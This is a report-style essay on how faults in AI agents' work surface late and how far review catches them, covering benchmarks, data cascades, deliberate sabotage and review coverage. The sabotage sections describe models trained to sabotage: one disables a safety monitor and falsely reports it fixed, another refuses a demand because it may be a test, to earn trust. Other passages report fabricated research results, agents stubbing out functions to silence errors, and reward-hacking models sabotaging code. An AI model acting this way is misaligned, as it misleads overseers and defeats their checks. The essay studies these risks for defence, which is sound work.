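The loss averaged 1% per interaction, but most of it came from occasional large mistakes rather than gradual decline. The researchers call a round trip a critical error if it lowers the score by at least ten percentage points. Only 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a critical error within 20 interactions, but these errors caused 86.3% of its total loss.

Critical errors lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs. They occurred in only 38.1% of runs, so they lowered the score by about 50 points per affected run (19.2 / 0.381), although later edits sometimes recovered part of the loss. The other runs lost less than 5 points on average. Few documents therefore scored near the overall figure of about 81%. Roughly six in ten remained almost intact, and the rest lost about half their content.

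This makes a short trial misleading, because a user who finds nothing wrong after one or two edits has learned little about how the agent will do on the twentieth. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical error in the first round trip. Of the runs that eventually had one, about five in six had none in the first round trip.

A spot check of the finished document has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent puts 12 of a ledger's 400 entries in the wrong category, and a reviewer picks 20 entries at random. There is a 54% chance that the sample includes none of the 12. Even if it includes one, the reviewer may not recognise the error without the original ledger.

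Better models may also leave faults that are harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest of the Claude models' loss was content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to catch because counting the entries reveals only missing rows.

The researchers also tried a language model, GPT 5.4, as the reviewer, having it compare original and restored documents and rate how similar their content was. When the two documents were about the same length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the programs written for each domain. Language model reviewers tended to rate damaged documents highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

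Both checks were run after the edits with the same two documents available, so timing does not explain the difference in sensitivity. The programs were more sensitive because they compared every ingredient or ledger entry. They take almost no resources to run, but somebody had to write one for each domain.

### What the benchmark leaves open

The 25% figure is not a forecast for office work, because half of the edits undo the other half, which real users seldom request, and nobody corrects the model between steps. The method also excludes edits with no exact inverse, such as improving the style of a letter. Readers cannot tell from a low score whether the model erred in the edit or in the inverse. However, real documents can be much longer than 5,000 tokens, and the experiments suggest that longer documents degrade more.

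Microsoft Research published its follow-up post in May 2026, after the results had been widely discussed. It described the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool, and denied that the findings show AI is useless for professional work. It also argued that commercial systems can reduce the damage through repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight, and that the experiment's simple tools do not represent such systems. That is a reasonable objection to applying the 25% figure directly to a commercial product. However, the post gives no measurements of how much damage the extra checks prevent, and Microsoft sells AI products for office work.

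The models have also improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and 16 months later GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well preserve more.

Some of these newer models still struggle with spreadsheets. Surge AI, a company that supplies AI training data, includes a test called GDP.xlsx in *DAYJOB*, its page of benchmark results. Models have to follow evidence across a workbook and produce an answer that a professional could rely on. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3%. The test measures correct answers rather than preserved content, so it cannot show whether newer models damage fewer files. A wrong answer can still become a latent fault if somebody copies it into a report.

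### Research results without a valid experiment

The corrupted data in a research paper may be its main finding. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at three major machine learning conferences. For each task, an agent had to think of an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and write a paper. They tested six language models and an advanced coding agent.

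The models produced coherent ideas and well-structured papers, but in about 80% of cases the coding agents reported fabricated or invalid results. A fabricated result does not come from a real experiment, while an invalid one may come from a real experiment that does not support the conclusion, for instance because a model's test questions were also in its training data. The agents date from 2025, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for current systems.

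A reader of the finished paper would have trouble noticing either problem, because an invented accuracy of 84.2% looks the same as a measured one. Detecting the invented figure requires checking the experiment's code and logs or running the experiment again. The shortcut in the fruit-fly analysis was even harder to spot, because the measurements were real and the answer was acceptable.

Later research can spread a false result. Suppose a review averages five studies of a new drug. Four find an improvement of 2%, and the fifth reports an invented improvement of 12%. The average is 4%, twice what the four real studies found. If a hospital cites the review in its guidelines, withdrawing the invented study will not correct the guidelines. Somebody has to recalculate the average, and the hospital has to learn that it changed.

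### Data cascades

The best-known study of how data faults spread, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), concerns datasets that people collected. It draws on interviews between May and July 2020 with 53 people who built AI systems for purposes such as detecting cancer, deciding on loans and protecting wildlife. Of these, 23 worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. Two researchers sorted the answers by the causes, effects and warning signs of data problems.

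They call the pattern they found a data cascade, defined as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Among the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The table shows the four main causes, with an example of each.

| Cause | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the real world differed from the training data | 54.7% | A slight movement of a camera made a system miss traffic violations |
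| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% | A system predicted the wrong poaching locations because its data omitted most attacks |
| The people collecting data had other priorities | 32.1% | Field staff left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations documented their data badly | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed its format |

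The cascades with physical causes took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after a system was in use. The consequences ranged from wasted work to abandoned projects and harm to the people the systems were supposed to help.

One reason for the delay was that developers mostly judged their data by how well the finished model performed. They trained a model on most of a dataset and tested it on the rest. If the dataset omits most poaching attacks, the test omits them too, and the model can score well while predicting poaching in the wrong places. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands a request can write tests with the same misunderstanding. The developers in the poaching project learned what the data lacked only after patrollers who knew the area disputed the predictions.

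Good records made problems easier to trace. Two interviewees from an aquaculture project took detailed notes while collecting data in a Nordic ocean, and even recorded the time of a lunch break. When they later investigated a fault in the data, the note about the lunch break helped them save a large part of the dataset.

Sambasivan and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through professional networks and relied on their memories, so the 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general. It is the share of interviewees who had ever had such an experience, not the share of datasets with faults. The interviews also predate today's agents.

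The study is still relevant to agents because they can make the same kinds of mistake when preparing a dataset. One interviewee working on clean energy had to guess what the undocumented timestamps in a power plant's records meant, and the timestamps turned out not to match the satellite data. An agent with the same records would also have to guess. If it didn't mention the guess in its summary, the next user would have no reason to question the times.

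### One wrong column, from dataset to decision

In an invented example of how repairs multiply, a company rents out 4,000 forklifts in the United States and 2,000 in Britain. On 5 January it asks an agent to combine the two service registers into one table. Dates in the American register have the month first, and dates in the British one have the day first. The agent reads every date as month first if that gives a valid date, so a British 12/01, which means 12 January, becomes 1 December. It reads 25/01 correctly because there is no 25th month.

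Each forklift had its last service during the previous calendar year. On 132 days of the year, swapping the day and month gives a different valid date. If the British services were spread evenly over the year, about 723 entries in the column are now wrong, by four months on average. None of them is missing, impossible or in the future, so routine checks don't catch them.

In February, an engineer uses the table and the company's breakdown records to train a model that predicts which forklifts need a service soonest. The engineer holds out a random fifth of the rows for testing, but about the same share of dates is wrong there, so the test doesn't expose the fault. Some forklifts break down even though they appear to have been serviced recently, so the model gives servicing too little weight. This distorts its predictions for all 6,000 forklifts, including the American ones with correct dates.

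In March, the company uses the predictions to postpone 1,000 services until the autumn. One of these is for a British forklift last serviced on 12 January of the previous year, although the table gives 1 December. On the day the agent combined the registers, that service was 358 days old but appeared to be 35. The forklift's brakes fail on 20 July, 196 days after the fault entered the table. On 3 August, a mechanic notices that the date on the machine's service sticker doesn't match the table.

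Correcting the column is now only the start of the repair.

| What the fault has reached | Damage | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 723 wrong dates | Import the British dates again without losing services recorded since January |
| Model | Underestimates the effect of servicing | Train it again on the corrected table and repeat the test |
| Predictions | Unreliable for all 6,000 forklifts | Calculate them again and inform everyone who used the old ones |
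| Decision | 1,000 postponed services | Review every postponement and inspect forklifts that may be overdue |

The first step is easy if the company has kept the original British register. The model needs retraining because it does not store the 723 dates as separate entries that an engineer could correct. The breakdown records since March, which are part of the new training data, come from forklifts that the company serviced on a bad schedule, so they may not show how often machines fail on a normal one.

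In January, somebody could have found the fault by comparing ten randomly chosen British dates with the original register, because there was an almost 99% chance that at least one would be wrong. Reading all 6,000 dates without the register would probably have revealed nothing, since each date looks normal.

The same comparison would work just as well in June, but the repair would be much larger. Nobody used the table until the engineer trained the model in February, so until then a review after the task was nearly as good as checking the dates while the agent worked. The first reuse of a dataset is therefore a practical deadline for a deep review. A reviewer who found the fault after the February training but before March would have had to order retraining, and one who found it later would also have had to reconsider 1,000 postponed services.

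## Deliberate sabotage meant to surface late

The agent misread 723 of the 2,000 British dates in the forklift company's column in the same way, so checking ten at random would almost certainly have exposed the mistake. If the agent had instead changed a single date on purpose, a random sample of ten would have had only a 1 in 200 chance of including it.

### Average depth and weakest depth

Accidental faults occur wherever the work is difficult or the request is unclear, but a saboteur chooses where to put a fault and has a strong reason to pick a place where they expect weak review.

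Suppose a review finds 80% of faults of kind A, 60% of kind B and 5% of kind C. If half of all accidental faults are of kind A, 30% are of kind B and 20% are of kind C, the review finds 59% of accidental faults overall. But a saboteur who knows the review's weaknesses will plant a fault of kind C, which the review has only a 5% chance of finding.

The team could raise its overall detection rate to about 66% by finding either 95% of kind A or 40% of kind C. For accidental faults, the two improvements are almost equally good. Only the second helps against a saboteur who plants the kind of fault the review is worst at finding, and it raises the chance of catching that fault from 5% to 40%. A detection rate measured on accidental faults therefore doesn't predict how many planted ones will be found, and a team that works only on improving that rate may leave its weakest point unchanged. The 5%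 is a worst case, because a saboteur might misjudge what the review tends to miss.

Intent does little to strengthen the case for live supervision, because a complete record also preserves any written reasoning that gives the agent away.

### One planted fault among a thousand changes

Few teams can review everything deeply, so they may review only a sample. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, 30 of which contain an accidental fault, and a team deeply reviews a random 5%, or 50 changes. Assume for simplicity that the review finds every fault in those 50 changes.

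The sample will contain 1.5 faulty changes on average, with a 79% chance of at least one. One sample gives only a rough idea of the fault rate, but after ten such batches the team will have found about 15 faults in 500 changes, which suggests a rate of 3% (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7% to 4.9%). The team can use this estimate to decide whether the agents need better instructions or more tests, even without having looked at most of the faulty changes.

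If one of the 1,000 changes contains a planted fault, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If reviewers notice 60% of the faults in the changes they examine, which is more realistic than noticing all of them, the chance of finding it falls to 3%. Even with perfect review, the team would have to examine 950 changes to have a 95% chance of catching it. A low rate of accidental faults doesn't show whether a planted one exists.

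Sampling works better against an agent that sabotages often. If an agent plants faults in k separate changes, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 51% for 14 faults and 90% for 45. Discovering a planted fault is also more useful than discovering an accidental one, because it gives the team a reason to re-examine everything else the agent wrote.

A team can do even better if it knows which changes could cause serious harm. If only 40 of the 1,000 changes affect payments or passwords, reviewing all 40 takes less work than reviewing the random sample and covers every fault planted there. This depends on identifying those 40 correctly, so reviewing a small random sample of the rest helps guard against mistakes in the list.

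### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known precedent involved a human contributor to XZ Utils, a set of open-source file compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools largely alone for years. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share the work. By 2023, Jia Tan could publish new versions of the software.

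On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on affected servers. The preparation had taken about 28 months.

The backdoor lasted 34 days. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring its speed on a test version of Linux when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor publicly on 29 March. The affected versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux, so few servers in ordinary use had installed them.

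Freund found the backdoor by chance while investigating slow logins. He was not reviewing XZ Utils and had no reason to suspect it, but he investigated far more deeply than anyone had when the code entered the project. The project's own review offered little protection because the saboteur had become one of the people responsible for it.

The 28 months and the 34 days may not be typical, since they come from a single case, XZ Utils, which is public only because the backdoor failed. The case is relevant to agents mainly because a good record can make later reviews shallower. An agent could build such a record much faster than Jia Tan did, since a team might merge several hundred of its pull requests in a few months.

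### Auditing models trained to sabotage

Open-source projects can examine a contributor's work but can rarely test the contributor. An AI developer can do both, because it can give a model thousands of invented tasks before releasing it. This testing is particularly important for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because it uses existing models to write research code, generate training data and monitor other agents. A model that sabotaged this work could make the next generation of models less safe.

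Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's audit would detect a sabotaging model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers, and gave two other versions no sabotage training. The saboteurs were "overt" because the researchers did not train them to make the sabotage hard to detect or to evade the audit.

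An automated auditing agent called Petri then tested all five models, using about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who performs the same role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

One transcript shows how such sabotage could become a latent fault. A user asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model turned off the monitor's misbehaviour detection and reported that it had fixed the service. The monitor could then have started normally and raised no alarms, so it would have looked like a working monitor with nothing to detect.

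Petri, the automated auditor, would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs by itself. The model with the most blatant training stood out in Petri's overall report and average scores, but the other two scored about the same as the harmless models. Petri had almost always flagged their sabotage in the individual transcripts. That evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

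Bowman worked from the same transcripts that the automated summary was based on, so the difference lay in how closely they were examined. But Treutlein and colleagues believe that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less than any of the five test models.

### Why careful saboteurs are a harder case

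All three saboteurs sometimes acted in ways that no honest mistake could explain, and auditors got them to state their intentions in writing. A careful saboteur might never reveal its intentions and might make each of its faults look like an ordinary mistake. Reading individual transcripts would then not be enough, and an auditor would have to check whether the model did worse on average than it should. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

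Rare sabotage can also escape a large audit. A model that sabotages 1% of its tasks would sabotage about 21 of 2,100 tests on average. If it sabotages one task in 10,000, the audit has an 81% chance of containing no examples, but a million real tasks would still contain about 100 planted faults. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a similar concern from Anthropic, which expects narrowly targeted bad behaviour to be especially difficult to catch.

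A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. In one of the audit's transcripts, an employee demanded that a saboteur release another model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered that the demand might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later, and it refused. An auditor who couldn't see this reasoning would probably have counted the refusal in the saboteur's favour.

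A model may learn to sabotage even when nobody intends it to. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When it worked as a coding agent on the researchers' own project, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code. Because the researchers had made cheating easy to learn, the experiment shows that training can unintentionally produce sabotage, but not how often ordinary training does.

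Anthropic has also published simulated cases in which agents covertly changed code. The researchers invented situations where a failure would be harmful, then read the transcripts for problems. These cases show what agents can do under pressure, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents do it in everyday work.

### What Anthropic concludes about its own models

Anthropic regularly assesses the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through deliberate misbehaviour, including latent faults such as poisoned training data or backdoors that help future models. Anthropic (2026) explains that its safety policy requires the company to make a case against such risks once a model can do enough AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold, but this had become so hard to judge that it committed to writing reports on these risks anyway.

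Anthropic's ratings of sabotage risk from its own models have become slightly less reassuring. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that models deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gave almost the same rating. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models.

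In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported no new concerning alignment properties in Claude Opus 5 compared with Claude Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated very low. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the risk rating for Opus 5 itself as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

In August, Anthropic raised its broader estimate to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In September, Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of "low".

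Anthropic's case rests largely on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. In tests, they have trouble doing complicated reasoning without writing it down, and disguising what they do. The company also argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, so monitoring would catch at least one. Most of the misbehaviour it has observed seems aimed at completing the assigned task, as when Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails.

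Like the sampling arithmetic, the argument from repeated attempts is fairly convincing for a plan that needs dozens of separate actions, but much less so for harm that needs only one well-placed fault. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the August assessment, thezvi doubts that the monitoring is good enough even for repeated attempts, because Anthropic discovered unauthorised intrusions by its models only in a later review. He also notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities.

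Outside reviewers have examined some of these assessments. The research organisation METR (2025) says it saw unredacted drafts of the pilot report. After reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are useful evidence about open misbehaviour and the model's capabilities, but poor evidence about faults meant to surface late, since a backdoor planted in February for use the following year would not have caused an incident by March.

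METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about a different danger, the automation of research. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not.

### Sabotage or accidents

As of early October 2026, no deployed agent is publicly known to have planted a long-dormant fault on its own initiative. This is only weak reassurance, because a planted fault may look like an accident even after someone finds it, and most agent-written code is too recent for a long-delayed failure to have happened yet. Still, researchers have found thousands of accidental faults in agent-written code, so anyone who expects sabotage to cause more harm has to base that on how severe it could be, since there are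 no known cases to cite.

A saboteur can choose the most damaging point to attack, whereas accidents are scattered across important and unimportant work. Copies of one model may also work for thousands of organisations, so a harmful tendency in the model could affect all of them. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes a future in which AI developers or governments rely on models to write large amounts of critical code. NDTV reports that a model in that position could insert security vulnerabilities and exploit them, or manipulate decisions.

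Critics think the focus on deliberate sabotage is too narrow. Anthropic's August threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, so a rating of "low" does not rule out failures like the invoice export or the misread forklift dates. thezvi argues that incidental harm can be just as serious, and points to recent failures at OpenAI in which agents corrupted part of the training process, mostly without intending harm. He also cites AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who observed that an agent can create a dangerous situation just by carelessly starting other agents or training a new model.

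The two sides disagree partly about probabilities. If 30 accidental faults cost a company $10,000 each, the total is $300,000. A planted fault that would cost $1 billion has the same expected cost if its probability is about 1 in 3,300. Nobody has measured that probability for any deployed agent, and ratings such as "very low" and "low" are too vague to tell whether it is above or below 1 in 3,300.

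## How much review agent work receives

Many agent pull requests in open-source projects show no sign that anyone examined them.

### What counts as a recorded review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects in the AIDev dataset and found that 61.4% had no recorded review by either a person or an AI tool. Another 23% had reviews only from AI tools, so 84% had no recorded human participation. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite the 61.4% figure as the share without human review, but it leaves out the pull requests that only AI tools reviewed.

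The 84% is only a rough guide to how many pull requests nobody read carefully. Approving a change without a comment would count as no review, even if the maintainer had read every line, because the data doesn't show whether they read it. But a person who wrote only "thanks" would count as a participant.

The low coverage also seems to have little to do with agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the ag

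ents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. But about 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Counting all human comments as review therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' work.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives a lower figure. On average, 34.5% of a project's agent pull requests and 30.5% of its human ones entered the project without human review. The average weights every project equally, so a few busy projects with little review affect it less.

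The person who reviews an agent's pull request is most often the one who started the agent. The review is independent in the sense that this person did not write the code. But if their request to the agent was vague, as with the invoice export, they may read the code with the same assumptions that made the request vague.

The evidence on review speed is mixed. *3100 Opinions* found that agent pull requests merge several times faster than human ones, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues write that agent pull requests finish "within minutes to hours". But the source they cite for this, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), reports similar review times for agent and human pull requests. A quick merge may also mean only that the change was small. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated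 code than for human code, so reviewers who engage with agents' work seem to take it seriously.

AI tools review some of the pull requests that people don't, but their comments may be of little use. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that closed without merging. In 60% of them, no more than 30% of the AI comments counted as useful feedback. The sample excluded merged pull requests, where the comments may be better.

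### A company that doubled its output

Open-source projects rely partly on volunteers, but reviews also became thinner at a well-funded, mid-sized software company when AI increased its output. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

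| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

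Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Given the shares in the table, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled.

After the mandate, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision. They were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. The thinning of review therefore seems to have affected all the company's code, whether or not AI wrote it.

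### Whether quality held

He and colleagues checked whether lighter review had let more faults through. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. They also looked at whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug-fix pull request in the same project soon afterwards. Authors did so more often after AI-authored changes, but they also opened more pull requests for new features, which suggests they were busier. The gap between the two increases was 0.3 percentage points after seven days (p = 0.78) and 0.6 points after 14 days (p = 0.63).

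One reading is that code quality did not fall. If the company had been merging many visibly broken changes, somebody would probably have reverted or repaired them within days. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the earlier human comments may have prevented few faults.

The other reading is that two weeks is too short to tell. Suppose 5% of changes used to contain a fault that takes 200 days on average to be triggered, and lighter review doubled that share to 10%. Only about 7% of those faults would be triggered within 14 days, so even if developers repaired every resulting failure immediately, the share of changes needing a repair in that time would rise by only 0.34 percentage points.

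The study could easily miss a rise that small. A difference of 0.3 points with a p-value of 0.78 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −2 to +2.5 points. That range includes the 1.3-point gap in verified fixes over 30 days between agent and human code in open-source projects. The measure is also coarse, because it counts any bug fix by the same author in the same project, whichever file it changes, and leaves out fixes by colleagues.

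The revert figures aren't limited to two weeks, so they are somewhat better evidence about later problems. But the share of AI-authored code rose most steeply after November 2025, so faults in much of it had less than six months to surface. Developers may also repair an old change rather than revert it, because other code depends on it by then.

The first reading is reasonable for faults that show up quickly, but the second is stronger for latent faults, because the study could hardly have detected even a large increase in them. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they note that their measures miss incidents and maintenance problems.

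### How long it takes to read the code

He and colleagues' data also show why reviewers struggled to keep up. The average active developer's pull requests changed 5,246 lines a month before the mandate and 12,505 in April 2026. Assuming a careful reader covers 300 lines an hour, a colleague would have needed about 17 hours to read one developer's monthly changes before the mandate and about 42 hours afterwards. That is more than a working week, and the colleague would also have their own code to write.

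Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, is a more extreme case. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026. At times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

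Reading 535,496 lines once at 300 lines an hour would take about 1,785 hours, or almost 45 working weeks. At 1,000 lines an hour, it would still take 535 hours, about twice the number of hours in 11 days. Both estimates understate the work, because the final pull request added 1,009,272 lines.

Sumner therefore relied on other checks. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were instructed to assume the code was wrong. Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. On one operating system they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, tried commands himself and compared "a lot of the code" with the original. He merged the translation once every test passed on all platforms.

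Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claim that the developers adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, since a test can be edited without being skipped or deleted.

The AI reviewers found serious bugs before the merge, including one that would have made the program use memory after releasing it. By July, the team had also found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

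In one case, the original Zig program registered a file and checked the result inside an "assert" statement, which Zig runs in every version of a program. The Rust equivalent, "debug_assert!", runs only in the version developers use for testing, because the compiler removes it from the version users install. The released program therefore stopped registering the file, and automatic page refresh broke for some web projects. A reviewer comparing the two lines would have found them almost identical, and running the developers' version would not have exposed the problem.

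In another case, Claude had left a temporary value in the code that sets how many long file names Bun can store, which cut the limit from 8.4 million to 270,272. Small projects worked normally, but Bun crashed on some large ones.

Nineteen known faults may be a good result for a translation of this size, and Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. But Sumner supervised the work and works for the company that sells the model, and the account cannot show how many faults remain. Some would already be in widely used software, because Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, before any stable release. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code.

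New changes have kept arriving since the merge. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. Some may be duplicates that nobody intends to merge, and an open pull request can't yet harm users. But maintainers would have to read quickly just to keep the backlog from growing.

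### Approving one step at a time

A reviewer who would have too much code to read at the end could instead approve each of the agent's steps as it happens. Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days, which helped with problems visible in their actions. About two minutes into the main translation, he saw that copies of Claude were running commands that interfered with one another's work, and he changed their instructions. Later, he noticed that they were replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders to make error messages disappear.

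The agents made 6,502 commits. Sumner could have approved them all in about 18 hours by spending ten seconds on each, but that is only long enough to see what kind of action an agent is taking, not whether the code is right. The commits added at least 155 lines each on average, which takes about half an hour to read at 300 lines an hour.

Breaking up the reading also makes it less effective. If an agent asks for approval 60 times during an hour's work and its supervisor spends ten seconds on each request, the supervisor spends ten minutes reviewing in 60 pieces, with other work in between. In ten uninterrupted minutes, the supervisor could read a finished 50-line change alongside its tests.

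For the invoice export, the supervisor might have approved the date comparison at one step and the test invoices, all issued around noon, twenty minutes later. Each looks harmless, and the fault is easier to spot when a reviewer considers both together and asks what happens to an invoice issued late in the evening. Step-by-step approval still helps prevent immediate damage, because the supervisor can often recognise the danger from the command alone.

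Frequent approval can also become a habit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the rest without it, though some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading. These figures concern finished pull requests, so they don't directly measure how people respond to an agent's requests during a task.

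Trust may add to the problem, because agents usually write tidy code with confident explanations, and a tired reader can mistake this for evidence that the code works. It is unclear how strong this effect is. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier research recorded what reviewers did but revealed little about how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes, including how much they trust them at first and what evidence they require.

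## What deeper checks find and what they cost

A team that can't read everything its agents write can still check some of it much more thoroughly than a reviewer who approves each step in ten seconds. The table lists six kinds of check from shallowest to deepest, though the order is approximate because a check's depth depends on the kind of fault.

| Check | What goes in | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
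|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Code and a set of rules | Known suspect patterns | Faults that match no rule | Seconds of computing |
| New tests and fuzzing | A running program and many inputs | Crashes, and wrong results if somebody has defined the right ones | Wrong results that look normal | Setup, then continuous computing |
| Reading the full record | The agent's messages, commands and results | Skipped steps, abandoned attempts and false reports | Mistakes that look reasonable at every step | Hours or days of reading |
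| Audit by another AI model | The work product, and sometimes the record | Errors of reasoning as well as known patterns | Whatever both models misunderstand | Computing, and time to sort the findings |
| Independent redoing by an expert | The original question | Wrong assumptions and unsupported conclusions | Mistakes the expert shares | Days or months of expert time |
| Formal proof | A precise statement about the work | Any exception to the statement | Everything the statement leaves out | Computing, and expert time to check the statement |

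### What static analysis missed in "Broken by Default"

Static analysis found many of the code faults described so far. To measure how much it misses, Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, compared six established tools with COBALT, which their own company made. COBALT far outperformed them, so the study's design deserves a close look.

The study used 500 programming requests, 100 in each of five areas where security mistakes are likely: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and user input. One request was for a C function that reads n integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory. Seven models each answered every request, producing 3,500 pieces of code.

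COBALT looks for suspect patterns and passes some of them to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions. In the example, each integer takes 4 bytes, so the function requests 4n bytes of memory. If the computer multiplies with 32 bits, the result wraps around to zero at 4,294,967,296. Z3 can find a value of n that triggers this, such as 1,073,741,825. The true product is 4,294,967,300, which becomes 4, so the program reserves 4 bytes and then tries to store more than a billion integers there.

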